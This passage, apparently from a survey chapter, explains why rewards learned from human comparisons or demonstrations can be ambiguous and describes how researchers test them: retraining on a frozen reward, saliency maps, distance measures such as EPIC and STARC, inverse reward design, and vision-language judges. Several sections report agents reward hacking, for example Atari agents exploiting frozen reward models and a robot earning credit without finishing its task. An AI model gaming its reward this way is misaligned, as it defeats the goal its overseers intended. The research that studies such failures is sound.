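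Errors in the estimate can still cause problems when episodes have no fixed length. If the estimated scores around some loop add up to more than zero, the agent can gain by circling forever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will try to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. Their results differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which agent would do better. Adding clips that continue past the end of an episode reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

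### No guarantee after a change

The garden is one example of a general result that Skalse and colleagues proved about changed dynamics, where the same actions lead to different outcomes. If two environments have the same states and actions, and the data from the first leave S'-redistribution open, then for any true reward and any choice of a number for each state-action pair, some reward fits all the data from the first environment and has an average equal to the chosen number in the second wherever the dynamics differ.

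The change in dynamics can be tiny. Suppose again that an action leads to ice or dry ground with equal probability, and that the true reward is 0 in both cases. A learned reward of 500 for ice and −500 for dry ground fits the data, since its average is 0. If the chance of ice rises to 51%, the average becomes 10. With larger rewards, the average could be arbitrarily far from 0.

Skalse and Abate measured how far apart the rewards that fit the data can be, on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, the distance between a reward and its negative. If the data leave redistribution open and the dynamics differ between environments in even one state, two rewards that fit the data can be a distance of 1 apart. Demonstrations from a suitably noisy expert determine the ranking of all policies in the original environment, but they guarantee nothing about the ranking in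 the new one.

A changed discount factor has the same effect under different assumptions. The data must leave potential shaping open, and the agent's actions must make some difference to what happens next. If a program learns a reward with discount factor $\gamma_1$ and an agent uses it with $\gamma_2$, the deposits no longer cancel. Each visit to a state leaves behind

$$(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,\Phi(s)$$

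discounted like any other reward. With factors of 0.99 and 0.95 and a deposit of 100, the agent gains 4 points per visit that have nothing to do with the goal. A learned advantage fails differently. If it is exact, the best action in every state scores 0 whatever happens later, so the discount factor has no effect at all. Someone who raises it to make the agent more patient will get the same behaviour as before.

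These theorems mainly concern demonstrations, and they cover the usual models of a demonstrator, who acts either optimally or with certain kinds of random error. They don't automatically cover error-prone comparisons of clips, which in the ideal case leave the reward undetermined only for steps that are impossible in the original environment. If the ice was always possible and only becomes more likely, a reward learned from such comparisons would still be correct. When the gates swap, the robot takes steps that were impossible before. If the reward depends on where a step leads, comparisons from the original garden don't constrain it for those new steps.

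However, the theorems do apply to clip comparisons if people judge by regret. Regret is a sum of advantages, and Skalse and colleagues show that potential shaping and S'-redistribution of the reward don't change the optimal advantage, so they don't change anything computed from it either. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on whether people score what happened in a clip or how well the agent was doing.

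### Ways to narrow the goal

One reply is to let the reward depend only on the current state and action. This rules out S'-redistribution, because the reward can't vary with the outcome, but potential shaping mostly remains, as it did in the garden. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from demonstrations, goes further by splitting the learned score into a reward that depends only on the state and a separate shaping term. Designers can discard the shaping term before they train an agent in another environment.

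A state-only reward works well in the garden if the owner cares about the gate. Comparisons of whole episodes then show that $y$ is worth 1 more than $x$, and after the swap the robot correctly takes L to reach $y$. But if the owner cares about the flowers, the robot crosses them under the same reward. Giving the flower bed its own state would solve this, but only if the designer already knew that the bed mattered. Skalse and colleagues make the more general point that restricting the reward assumes something about the goal that may be false.

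Data from a second environment need no such assumption. Write $a$ and $b$ for the learned rewards for L and R, and $c$ and $d$ for leaving through $x$ and $y$. If the owner cares about the flowers, unlimited error-prone comparisons of whole episodes in the two gardens give

$$(b+d)-(a+c)=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (b+c)-(a+d)=1$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $c=d$, so the gates are equally good and $b-a=1$. These results hold in both gardens. Skalse and colleagues recommend using data from more than one environment, citing earlier work by Amin and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues in which behaviour from several tasks reduced the ambiguity. Adding another kind of data from the same environment generally helps less, because most kinds leave similar things open there. CRED's redesigned maps use the same idea. The second environment must differ in a way that resolves the remaining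 ambiguity, so a garden with different flowers and the same gates would add nothing.

Another fair objection is that these worst-case theorems show only that a bad reward fits the data, not that a program would learn it. Nothing in the data suggests rewards of 500 and −500 for ice and dry ground, and a penalty on large weights would discourage them. Skalse and Abate consider this objection and conclude that assumptions about which rewards a program tends to learn can't restore the guarantee. If two true rewards produce the same data but call for different behaviour, the program learns the same thing in both cases and must be wrong in at least one.

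That argument has more force because both true rewards are ones a person could want. An owner who cares about flowers and an owner who cares about gates are both ordinary, and in the original garden they give identical answers about whole episodes. Preferring small rewards doesn't help to tell the two owners apart. If the program stores the four rewards separately and chooses the smallest ones that fit (by their sum of squares), it learns −¼ for L, ¼ for R, −¼ for $x$ and ¼ for $y$, which splits the credit evenly between the path and the gate. After the swap, both routes total zero, so the robot has no reason to prefer either.

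In the environment where people judge an agent's behaviour, the things they care about may coincide with things they don't care about. How often learned rewards fail depends on how often this happens. No theorem gives that frequency, so researchers have to measure it by training new agents on rewards that have already been learned.

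## Testing a learned reward apart from its agent

An agent's good behaviour doesn't show that its reward is right. The garden robot kept off the flowers only until someone swapped the gates. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example. The user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the reward model ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A as intended, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

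The way these agents train can also hide errors in the reward model. The model keeps changing during training, so the original agent learns from a series of versions. An early version may teach a robot to get up and a later one to run. By the end, the model has to be accurate only about running robots. A new agent trained from scratch has only the final version to learn from, including whatever score that version gives to lying on the floor.

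In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that a method whose reward can't train a new agent hasn't really learned a reward. At most, it has used a reward model to help train one policy. That may be enough for someone who wants only that policy in that environment, but not for teaching the same goal to a different robot or with a better algorithm. The 2017 backflip videos show the original agent, so they don't show whether its reward model could teach another agent to backflip.

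### Freezing the reward and starting again

The *retraining test* examines the reward model separately from the original agent:

1. Train a reward model and an agent together in the usual way.
2. Freeze the reward model, so that no further answers can change it.
3. Train a new agent, with random initial weights, on the frozen reward.
4. Score the new agent with the true reward, which the experimenters have kept hidden, and compare it with the original agent.

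In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran this test on nine games. Their original agents first imitated human demonstrations, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons per game, mostly from simulated judges. For each game, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained another agent on it for 50 million steps.

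The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, although learning from a finished reward model should have been easier because it avoided the poor early versions. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward rose during training in these three games while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen and judges could no longer correct it.

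Plotting both curves also helps explain a failure. If the predicted reward is high but the true score is low, the reward model is at fault. If both are low, the new agent may have failed to learn. Training another agent on the true reward with the same algorithm would help check this.

Human judges add two more possible causes, since they may give wrong answers or want something other than a high game score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge penalised deaths, which the score ignores. That penalty counts as an error only because the experiment used the game's score as its standard. In Q\*bert, the reward model trained by people couldn't distinguish covering one tile from covering two over 25 steps, but its totals over 1,000 steps matched the score well.

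### More training, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues devoted a whole study to retraining, whereas the Atari test took up half a page of a longer paper. They used HalfCheetah, where the built-in reward is essentially forward speed minus a penalty for large actions, and a simulated judge whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula. Each run collected 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips over 50 rounds. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds, so that its total training ranged from 1 to 8 million steps. At each setting, they ran the process ten times and trained five new agents on each frozen reward, for 50 retrainings per setting.

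Longer training improved the original agents and worsened the new ones. Someone who looked only at the original agents would have chosen the reward models from the 8-million-step runs, which were the worst for retraining.

This is probably because of the clips the judge compared. An original agent given 1 million steps trains for 20,000 steps between rounds, so the judge sees it at many stages of competence. An agent given 8 million steps trains for 160,000 between rounds and soon runs well, so most of the 2,000 comparisons are between good clips. When McKinney and colleagues plotted the clips' true rewards for example runs, the longer run's clips clustered at the high end, while the shorter run's covered the range much better. They suggest that the reward model overfits to good running and gives poor guidance to a new agent, which has to get through bad and mediocre movement first. In the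 endless Pong rally, by contrast, the judgements covered only a beginner's play.

This explanation remains a hypothesis. A direct test would add mediocre clips to the datasets from the longest runs and check whether retraining improved. If the hypothesis is right, discarding old answers, as the 2017 Atari runs did, could help the current agent but make the reward model less useful for training the next one.

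### A room that few clips showed

McKinney and colleagues' second experiment used a 20-by-20 grid in which a wall with a two-square gap separated an inner room from an outer one. The agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so few of the comparisons showed the outer room.

With a single network as the reward model, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent from its run. The original agents performed about the same either way, so testing only them would not have revealed the ensemble's benefit. The grid was small enough for the researchers to calculate the new policies directly from the frozen rewards instead of training agents, so a failure to learn cannot explain the poor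 results.

The failures came from squares in the outer room that a single network scored very high by accident. Suppose the inner room is worth 10 per step and one network gives an outer square 15. A policy that maximises this reward will leave the inner room for good. If the other four networks each give that square 2, the average is 4.6, and the policy stays inside. Averaging would not remove a mistake that all five share.

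In a third environment, a smaller grid with one goal square, training the original agent for longer did not noticeably harm retraining. McKinney and colleagues suggest that an agent in such a simple setting either finds the best policy or fails, so gradual decline is unlikely.

All the judges in the study were simulated, and all the true rewards were simple. HalfCheetah's true reward is close to a weighted sum of the reward model's inputs, so a failure there is more surprising than one on a backflip would be. Failures in harder tasks may have a different cause. McKinney and colleagues caution that ensembles and shorter training may not help at a larger scale. The HalfCheetah reward models were single networks, so the study doesn't show whether an ensemble would have prevented those failures.

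### What a reward model looks at

Retraining shows that a reward model fails but not what it has learned instead. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied methods for interpreting image classifiers to reward models. One method measures how much the predicted reward changes when a single pixel changes slightly. Another blurs one region of the image at a time and records how the reward changes. Both produce a *saliency map*, which marks the parts of the image that affect the output most. The researchers then created artificial inputs to test what the maps suggested.

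Michaud and colleagues trained their reward models on the true reward for each step of an expert's behaviour, which should be easier than learning from human choices. In one grid world, the goal block appears in one of two corners, and the agent earns 1 when it covers the block. The saliency map showed that the model hardly used the image from before the move, although that image is needed to locate the goal and work out the true reward. The researchers guessed that the model had instead learned to give 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. When they deleted the goal from the image, the model gave nearly 1 although the agent had not reached the goal. With two goals, it gave about 0 when the agent covered one, because the other was still visible.

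Michaud and colleagues then trained agents on this faulty reward in a world with two goals, and the agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Covering one of the two goals scored about 0 and doing anything else scored slightly less, so the best behaviour was still to go to a goal. A wrong reward can therefore pass a retraining test, even in a changed environment. They say this reward would fail if the world contained an object that removed all the goal blocks when touched, because the agent would go straight to that object.

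In the Atari game Seaquest, the score display was the most salient region, so the model could predict points by detecting when the digits changed. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to be useful, and the model relied on the ball instead. When the researchers hid the score, the Seaquest predictions became much noisier, yet agents trained on them scored 540, compared with 712 when the score was visible. Hiding the score also lowered the result for agents trained on the true reward, from 1,746 to 934, so the reward model may not be responsible for the drop from 712 to 540.

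Saliency maps don't require a true reward, but they are a poor guide to behaviour because they treat every change in the output as equally important. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 changes every output without affecting any decision, while a tiny change that swaps the best and second-best states can alter the whole policy. Yu and colleagues describe a partial remedy by Jenner and Gleave, who first use potential shaping to turn a reward into an equivalent one that is easier to interpret.

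### Measuring the distance between two rewards

In experiments with a true reward, researchers can compare it with the learned one directly, without training another agent. Subtracting one from the other would count differences in scale and potential shaping, which don't affect the best policy. EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is a distance that Gleave and colleagues designed to ignore such differences. It first converts each reward to a standard form:

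$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The extra terms estimate how rewarding it typically is to leave each state and cancel any potential shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a sample of steps and turns it into a distance:

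$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and exactly opposite ones 1. Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall. They learned rewards from simulated data by several methods, then trained new agents on each reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Scores closer to zero are better.

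| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Original agent | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical reward labels | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial method, states only | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial method, states and actions | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
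| "Mirage" | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The two adversarial methods, which learn from demonstrations, originally produced agents that performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but the methods' learned rewards were useless for training new agents. The reward learned from comparisons passed both tests, so preference learning does not always produce a fragile reward.

The researchers designed a reward called Mirage to make such distances misleading. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on steps from an expert, who never goes near that spot, and 0.017 on steps from a random agent. The distance revealed the error only on a mixture of expert and random behaviour, which often got past the wall and then wandered. There it was 0.40. The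 retraining test has a similar weakness, because it reveals errors only in places that the new agent visits.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose, even if the dynamics change, provided the sample covers the steps that the best policies for both rewards would take. The limit is loose, since with a discount factor of 0.99, a distance of 0.05 still allows a loss of at least 80 times the typical size of a reward. The guarantee also depends on knowing the true reward for steps that may be impossible in the original environment, where nobody could have judged them.

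Later distances address particular weaknesses in earlier ones. EPIC's standard form uses random pairs of states, including jumps that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) explains that this means using a reward model's scores outside its training data, where they are often inaccurate. That paper's distance, DARD, uses more realistic steps but requires knowing what each action leads to. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable steps, but an agent that moves one square at a time can take fewer than 400. Their distance, SRRD, is meant for samples that cover few of the conceivable steps. They found that rewards inferred from the same agent's behaviour were closer under SRRD than rewards from different agents, which is useful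 evidence but doesn't show how well SRRD predicts the results of retraining.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced distances that also ignore S'-redistribution and are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment. A small STARC distance guarantees that optimising the wrong reward does little harm in that environment, and a large one guarantees that it could do a lot. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, lost reward had a correlation of 0.86 with a STARC distance and 0.78 with both EPIC and DARD.

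This precision applies to one environment at a time, so a new environment needs a new calculation. No distance could guarantee harm in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference. STARC is also hard to estimate when states are continuous. In the Reacher arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, although the estimates ranked the test rewards correctly.

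A simpler measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, compares how two rewards rank whole episodes. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports it for several preference methods, using episodes from each method's own training. *PEBBLE*'s learned rewards scored 0.88 for a running cheetah but only 0.47 for a walking robot and 0.35 for a standing humanoid. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient instead of retraining, partly because retraining takes a lot of computation and partly because the coefficient covers all the episodes, not only the highest-ranked. But an agent in training looks for the highest-ranked behaviour, so a mistake at the top of the ranking does far more damage than one in the middle.

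### Accurate rewards that teach badly

Tests of prediction accuracy have the same problem. Suppose a reward model scores 99% of possible behaviours correctly and badly overrates the rest. Its average error is small, but an agent that searches through thousands of behaviours for the highest score will probably settle on an overrated one. Skalse and colleagues point out that optimisation also moves the agent away from the kind of behaviour in the test set. McKinney and colleagues cite a measurement of this effect by Bai and colleagues, who found that a language model's reward model predicted people's choices less well for high-scoring answers, which training makes more common.

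Even a reward model that predicts every choice as well as possible can be wrong about the goal, as happens when people judge by regret. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a similar case, in which judges compare two steps from the same state by the long-term value $V$ of the states they lead to. The paper proves that the state reward with the lowest possible loss then satisfies

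$$\hat r(s) - \hat r(s') = V(s) - V(s')$$

for any two states that a chain of comparisons connects. Suppose a prize worth 10 ends the episode, the discount factor is 0.9 and nothing else earns reward. The square next to the prize has a value of 9, although standing there achieves nothing. If the fitted rewards equal these values, an agent that takes the prize gets 10, while one that waits beside it for ever gets 9 per step, a discounted total of 90. The comparisons don't determine the zero point, so a different fit might not have this flaw, but its loss would be no lower.

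A reward model can also rank outputs correctly but score them too similarly for an agent to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses language models trained by policy gradient, which adjusts a policy according to the differences between the rewards its outputs receive. Suppose a policy usually produces one of three answers. One reward model gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order. Another gives 0, 1 and 0.9, which swaps the two best. The first model is more accurate, but the second moves the policy away from the worst answer much faster. The paper proves that if the rewards for a policy's outputs vary too little, the true reward rises slowly, however accurate the reward model is. This variation depends on the policy, so different starting policies may need different reward models. A reward that suits a half-trained agent might therefore give a new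 one very little to learn from.

Behaviour can also improve without the reward getting closer to the goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines four methods that repeatedly revise a reward function, and measures the EPIC distance from each round's best version to a reference reward. The trained policies improved from round to round, but the rewards came no closer to the reference. The distances stayed at about 0.2 to 0.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and between 0.3 and 0.45 on simulated walking and running robots, compared with 0.74 for random rewards. The revised rewards were still related to the reference, since a distance of 0.2 means a correlation of 0.92. But the sample contained only steps that a competent policy takes, so the distances are weak evidence about the rest of the environment.

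### Testing a goal that has no true reward

A novel objective has no hidden score, so the retraining test has to use human judgement instead. Held-out comparisons are easy to collect but cover only familiar behaviour, so clips of a newly trained agent are more informative. The experimenters can pair these with clips of the original agent and ask people which they prefer, without saying which agent is which. If the frozen reward model gives the new agent higher scores but people prefer the original, the new agent has probably found a loophole like those in Atari. With 100 such comparisons, the share of choices for each agent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

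The judges should preferably be people who neither supplied the training answers nor built the system, since the original judges may overlook the same things again. Showing whole episodes from several camera angles would also help judges avoid missing things. If a judge makes a mistake on 15% of pairs, even a perfect reward model can agree with that judge only 85% of the time, so experimenters need to know how consistent their judges are before they attribute disagreements to the model. New judges could also rank whole episodes, and experimenters could then use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare that ranking with the learned reward's.

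Gleave and colleagues suggest two ways to use distances without a true reward. One is to train reward models with different methods or data and see which cluster together, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be right. Such agreement is weak evidence if all the models learned from judgements that leave the same question open, as the judgements in the original garden did. The other is to collect a very large set of human judgements once, train a stand-in reward on it, and measure cheaper reward models against that. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new model is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the new model is within 0.15 of the true reward. But nobody can measure the stand-in's distance from the true reward for a novel objective, so researchers must either trust that the stand-in is accurate or check it with more human judgements.

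Testing in a deliberately changed environment can reveal errors that no amount of judging in the original would. What the test measures depends on whether experimenters move the trained policy or the learned reward to the new environment. When Gleave and colleagues moved a wall in their maze, policies trained in the original maze ran straight into it, which shows that the policies lacked skill in the new maze, not that the reward was wrong. They then trained a new agent in the changed maze on the frozen reward, and found that the reward learned from comparisons was still good there.

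Saliency maps can suggest which change to try. If a reward model for backflips depends heavily on the pattern of the floor, experimenters can change the pattern, train a new agent and ask people whether it still does backflips. This tests only the features that somebody thought to change, and Michaud and colleagues warn that engineers who find no fault this way may feel safer than they should.

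## Extending a learned reward to unseen objects and places

Deliberately changing an environment can reveal an error in a learned reward, but it doesn't show how to score whatever is new there. People can judge some new situations in advance, if somebody thinks to ask about them. For the rest, the program needs another source of information. Some of the missing information is common knowledge, such as the fact that hardly anyone wants a robot to drive into lava. But some depends on the person, since whether modelling clay belongs in a bag depends on what its owner is packing for.

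### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She writes a reward with only lawns and dirt paths in mind. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice never considered. She did not intend whatever value her formula gives it, and a robot that takes the formula literally may drive into the lava.

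Their proposal is to treat the formula as evidence of what Alice wants, and to remember which environment she wrote it for. They assume that she tends to write formulas that lead to good behaviour in that environment. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the probability that she writes the weights $\tilde w$ when she really wants the weights $w$ is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)$$

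Here $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature totals of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ there, and $\beta$ says how good a designer Alice is. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about what she wants:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the robot's belief before it sees the formula, and $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over all the formulas Alice could have written.

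Suppose the robot's route in training crosses eight squares of dirt and one of grass, so $\tilde\phi$ is $(8, 1, 0)$ in the order dirt, grass, lava. The lava weight is multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the numerator. It also drops out of $\tilde Z(w)$, because the training area has no lava for any formula to send the robot across. The robot therefore learns about dirt and grass from the formula, but its belief about lava doesn't change, provided its initial beliefs about the terrains were independent.

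Uncertainty about the reward helps only if the robot uses it when planning. For example, a robot might lose 1 point for each dirt square and consider three equally likely values for a lava square.

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut: 4 dirt, 2 lava | −24 | −4 | 6 | −7.3 | −24 |
| Detour: 10 dirt | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

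A robot that follows its reward formula literally will take the short cut through the lava if the formula happens to give lava a value of 0. So will a robot that maximises the average reward, because that amounts to planning with the average weights and ignoring the uncertainty about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot pick the route with the best worst case, which is the detour around the lava.

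They tested this in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a detector for each terrain. In a harder version it had no such detector, only 50 numbers per square whose typical values depended on the terrain. It still avoided lava if Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. Both the literal robot and the cautious one did worse if her reward used a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label a square of lava as the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to find a weighted sum of the 50 numbers that would explain behaviour based on the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain that sum was.

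### What caution can't decide

A robot that expects the worst of anything new also avoids good things, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. The worst case also depends on what counts as zero reward, which neither a stated reward nor a set of comparisons determines. In their tests, the best method was to measure every route against the robot's average behaviour in training, which pulls the robot towards routes like those in its training. They suspect the best reference point will vary from case to case.

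In the garden with the swapped gates, caution doesn't help the robot choose a route. One possible owner cares about the flowers and the other about the gate. After the swap, each route scores 1 for one owner and 0 for the other, so both have a worst case of 0. The robot can notice that it doesn't know which route to take and avoid a confident mistake, but then it has to ask.

The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the right one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that this list need not match the list of formulas the designer chooses from. Alice can write a reward based on grass and dirt while the robot considers rewards that depend on lava. But if the robot sees terrain only as red, green and blue values, there may be no weighted sum of those values that captures what she wants.

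*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) reduces the doubt by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several training environments. It treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward, so the robot can multiply their probabilities. If one environment contains lava, Alice's reward for it is evidence about lava. Here again, a second environment resolves what the first left uncertain, but only for terrain that appears in the training environments.

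### Replacing new objects with familiar ones

Someone watching Alice's robot would know at once that lava is bad and gold is good. Language models have absorbed a lot of this kind of knowledge. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) use that knowledge to extend a reward to objects it has never scored. Their method learns from demonstrations, though they say the reward could equally come from preferences.

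If a person shows a robot arm how to put a paintbrush in a backpack, the learned reward may amount to "pack the paintbrush", which is useless when the table holds modelling clay, a dish scrubber and a toothbrush. A program that compares objects by appearance would match the scrubber to the paintbrush, while one that compares their names might choose the toothbrush.

GIFT first gives a language model, GPT-4o, the person's demonstrations together with ordinary movements from a standard controller in the same scenes. The model compares the two and writes down a purpose, $\hat\omega$, such as "pack art supplies". For each new situation $s'$, the program then looks for the training situation that matches it best for that purpose:

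$$f_{\hat\omega}(s') = \arg\max_{s \in S^{\text{train}}} K(s, s' \mid \hat\omega)$$

$K$ measures similarity from 0 to 1. In practice the language model makes a yes-or-no decision about each object. It replaces a relevant object with a familiar one that serves the same purpose and labels any other object a "distractor". The position of the arm stays as it is. The old reward $R_\theta$ then scores the altered description of the movement $\xi'$:

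$$\tilde R_\theta(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) = R_\theta\big(f_{\hat\omega}(\xi')\big)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the learned reward $R_\theta$ is twice the paintbrush's closeness to the backpack, where closeness runs from 0 to 1. A movement that brings the clay to a closeness of 0.9 gets $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$, because the program scores the clay as a paintbrush. The same movement with the toothbrush gets 0. If the purpose had been "set aside painting supplies", the same $R_\theta$ would give the clay 0 and a set of watercolours 1.8.

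Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with a simulated arm. They measured how often the reward gave the higher score to the movement the user would prefer, using 250 pairs of movements per scene.

| Task | Purpose to infer | Improvement over the next best method |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a mug | Keep liquids away from things that water would damage | 7% |
| Sweeping up a spill | Sweep paper items away from the spill | 7% |
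| Packing a backpack | Pack art supplies, or pack reading material | 20% |
| Filling a drawer | Store valuables, or store electronics | 20% |

The work's summary cites more than 50 unseen objects, but the task description gives that as the total for training and testing combined. Either way, the test scenes used objects that were absent from training.

One of the rival methods used the same language model without the inferred purpose. The model was given the objects that had appeared in training and could apply common sense to new ones, but it wasn't given the purpose of the demonstrations, and it often dismissed objects that mattered. The backpack and drawer tasks show why common sense isn't enough. A novel belongs in the bag for one purpose but not for the other, and because both purposes are ordinary, the demonstrations are needed to tell which one this person has.

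The team repeated two tasks with a real Franka arm, using demonstrations recorded on that arm. They repeatedly drew sets of four movements, each handling a different unseen object, and converted the rewards into probabilities of choosing each movement. GIFT gave higher probabilities to packing the clay and storing an iPhone, and treated the misleading objects as distractors. These trials measured how likely each movement was to be chosen under the reward, not how often the robot finished packing. The iPhone is also a weak test of whether GIFT identified the task's purpose, since a phone counts as both a valuable and an electronic device.

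### When the inferred purpose is wrong

If GIFT infers the wrong purpose, it misjudges every object on which the inferred and intended purposes differ, always in the same direction. A single paintbrush could be an example of art supplies, painting supplies or things with wooden handles. The instructions require GPT-4o to name categories instead of particular objects, but can't specify how broad the category should be. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the level of abstraction can vary unpredictably, and that GIFT neither estimates its confidence nor abstains when confidence is low.

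They also derive a limit on the error that the replacement step can introduce:

$$\big|\tilde R_\theta(\xi' \mid \hat\omega) - R_\theta(\xi')\big| \le L \sum_t \Big(1 - K\big(f_{\hat\omega}(s'_t), s'_t \mid \hat\omega\big)\Big)$$

$L$ limits how quickly the reward can change as situations become less similar. This guarantee is weaker than it looks because it compares the new score with the one the old reward would have given the unfamiliar object, and GIFT is used precisely because that score may be arbitrary. The similarity $K$ also depends on the inferred purpose. If GIFT wrongly infers that the person is packing painting supplies, it can match an easel to the paintbrush with $K = 1$. The limit on the difference between the two scores is then zero, although the person may not want the easel.

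The simulated demonstrations came from a known reward function, so they were cleaner than a person's would be. The language model also received the objects' names, so it did not have to recognise the objects. The purpose is a short sentence, though, so a person can read and correct it before the robot acts. Amin and colleagues suggest asking users further questions to refine it.

### Judges that have seen other tasks

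A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images. Given a video and an instruction, it can judge whether a robot has carried out the instruction, even if nobody has judged that task before. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, describe several ways to get a reward from such a model without training it further. One measures how closely an image matches the text of the goal. Another asks the model whether the task is complete and uses the probability it gives to the answer "true". They regard the scores as reflecting general knowledge about what the words mean, not as a calibrated measure of progress.

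An agent that trains on these scores can exploit their errors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot had to fit a nut in an assembly task, and its only reward came from an untuned vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model had often given credit for success too early.

Researchers have therefore trained such models specifically to judge robots. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) needed examples of failure, because large collections of robot videos consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They created some by pairing successful videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short.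 Together with real failures from another dataset, this gave them about 45,000 training examples, each scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

The researchers then tested 22 models on 2,831 examples whose labels people had checked. None of the task descriptions had appeared in training, but the videos came from the same collections as the training videos. The larger, 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward was off by 0.67 of a point on average. GPT-5 mini, a general model from 2025, was off by 0.69, and GPT-5 by 0.81. Errors varied widely across the videos. GPT-5's ranged from 0.28 on one collection to 1.37 on another, and RoboReward's reached 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot.

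Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested *Robometer* further from its training data. They trained it on more than a million recordings of people and of 21 kinds of robot, then tested it on 976 new recordings from three institutions. These showed six kinds of body, three of which were missing from the training data. Part of the training uses preference comparisons like those of 2017, except that a program produces the answers. It ranks an expert's attempt above a failed one, a video that matches the instruction above one that doesn't, and a video played forwards above the same video partly reversed.

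| Training | Scores rise during successful attempts | Scores rank failed, partial and successful attempts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and recordings of failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Both measures run from −1 to 1. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean that about 82% of pairs were in the right order. RoboReward's two versions reached 0.50 and 0.47 on the same test. The comparisons and failures doubled the ranking score but hardly changed the first measure. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, explain that the first measure is not very informative because any score that simply rises with time would do well on it.

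### Compared with a person's reward

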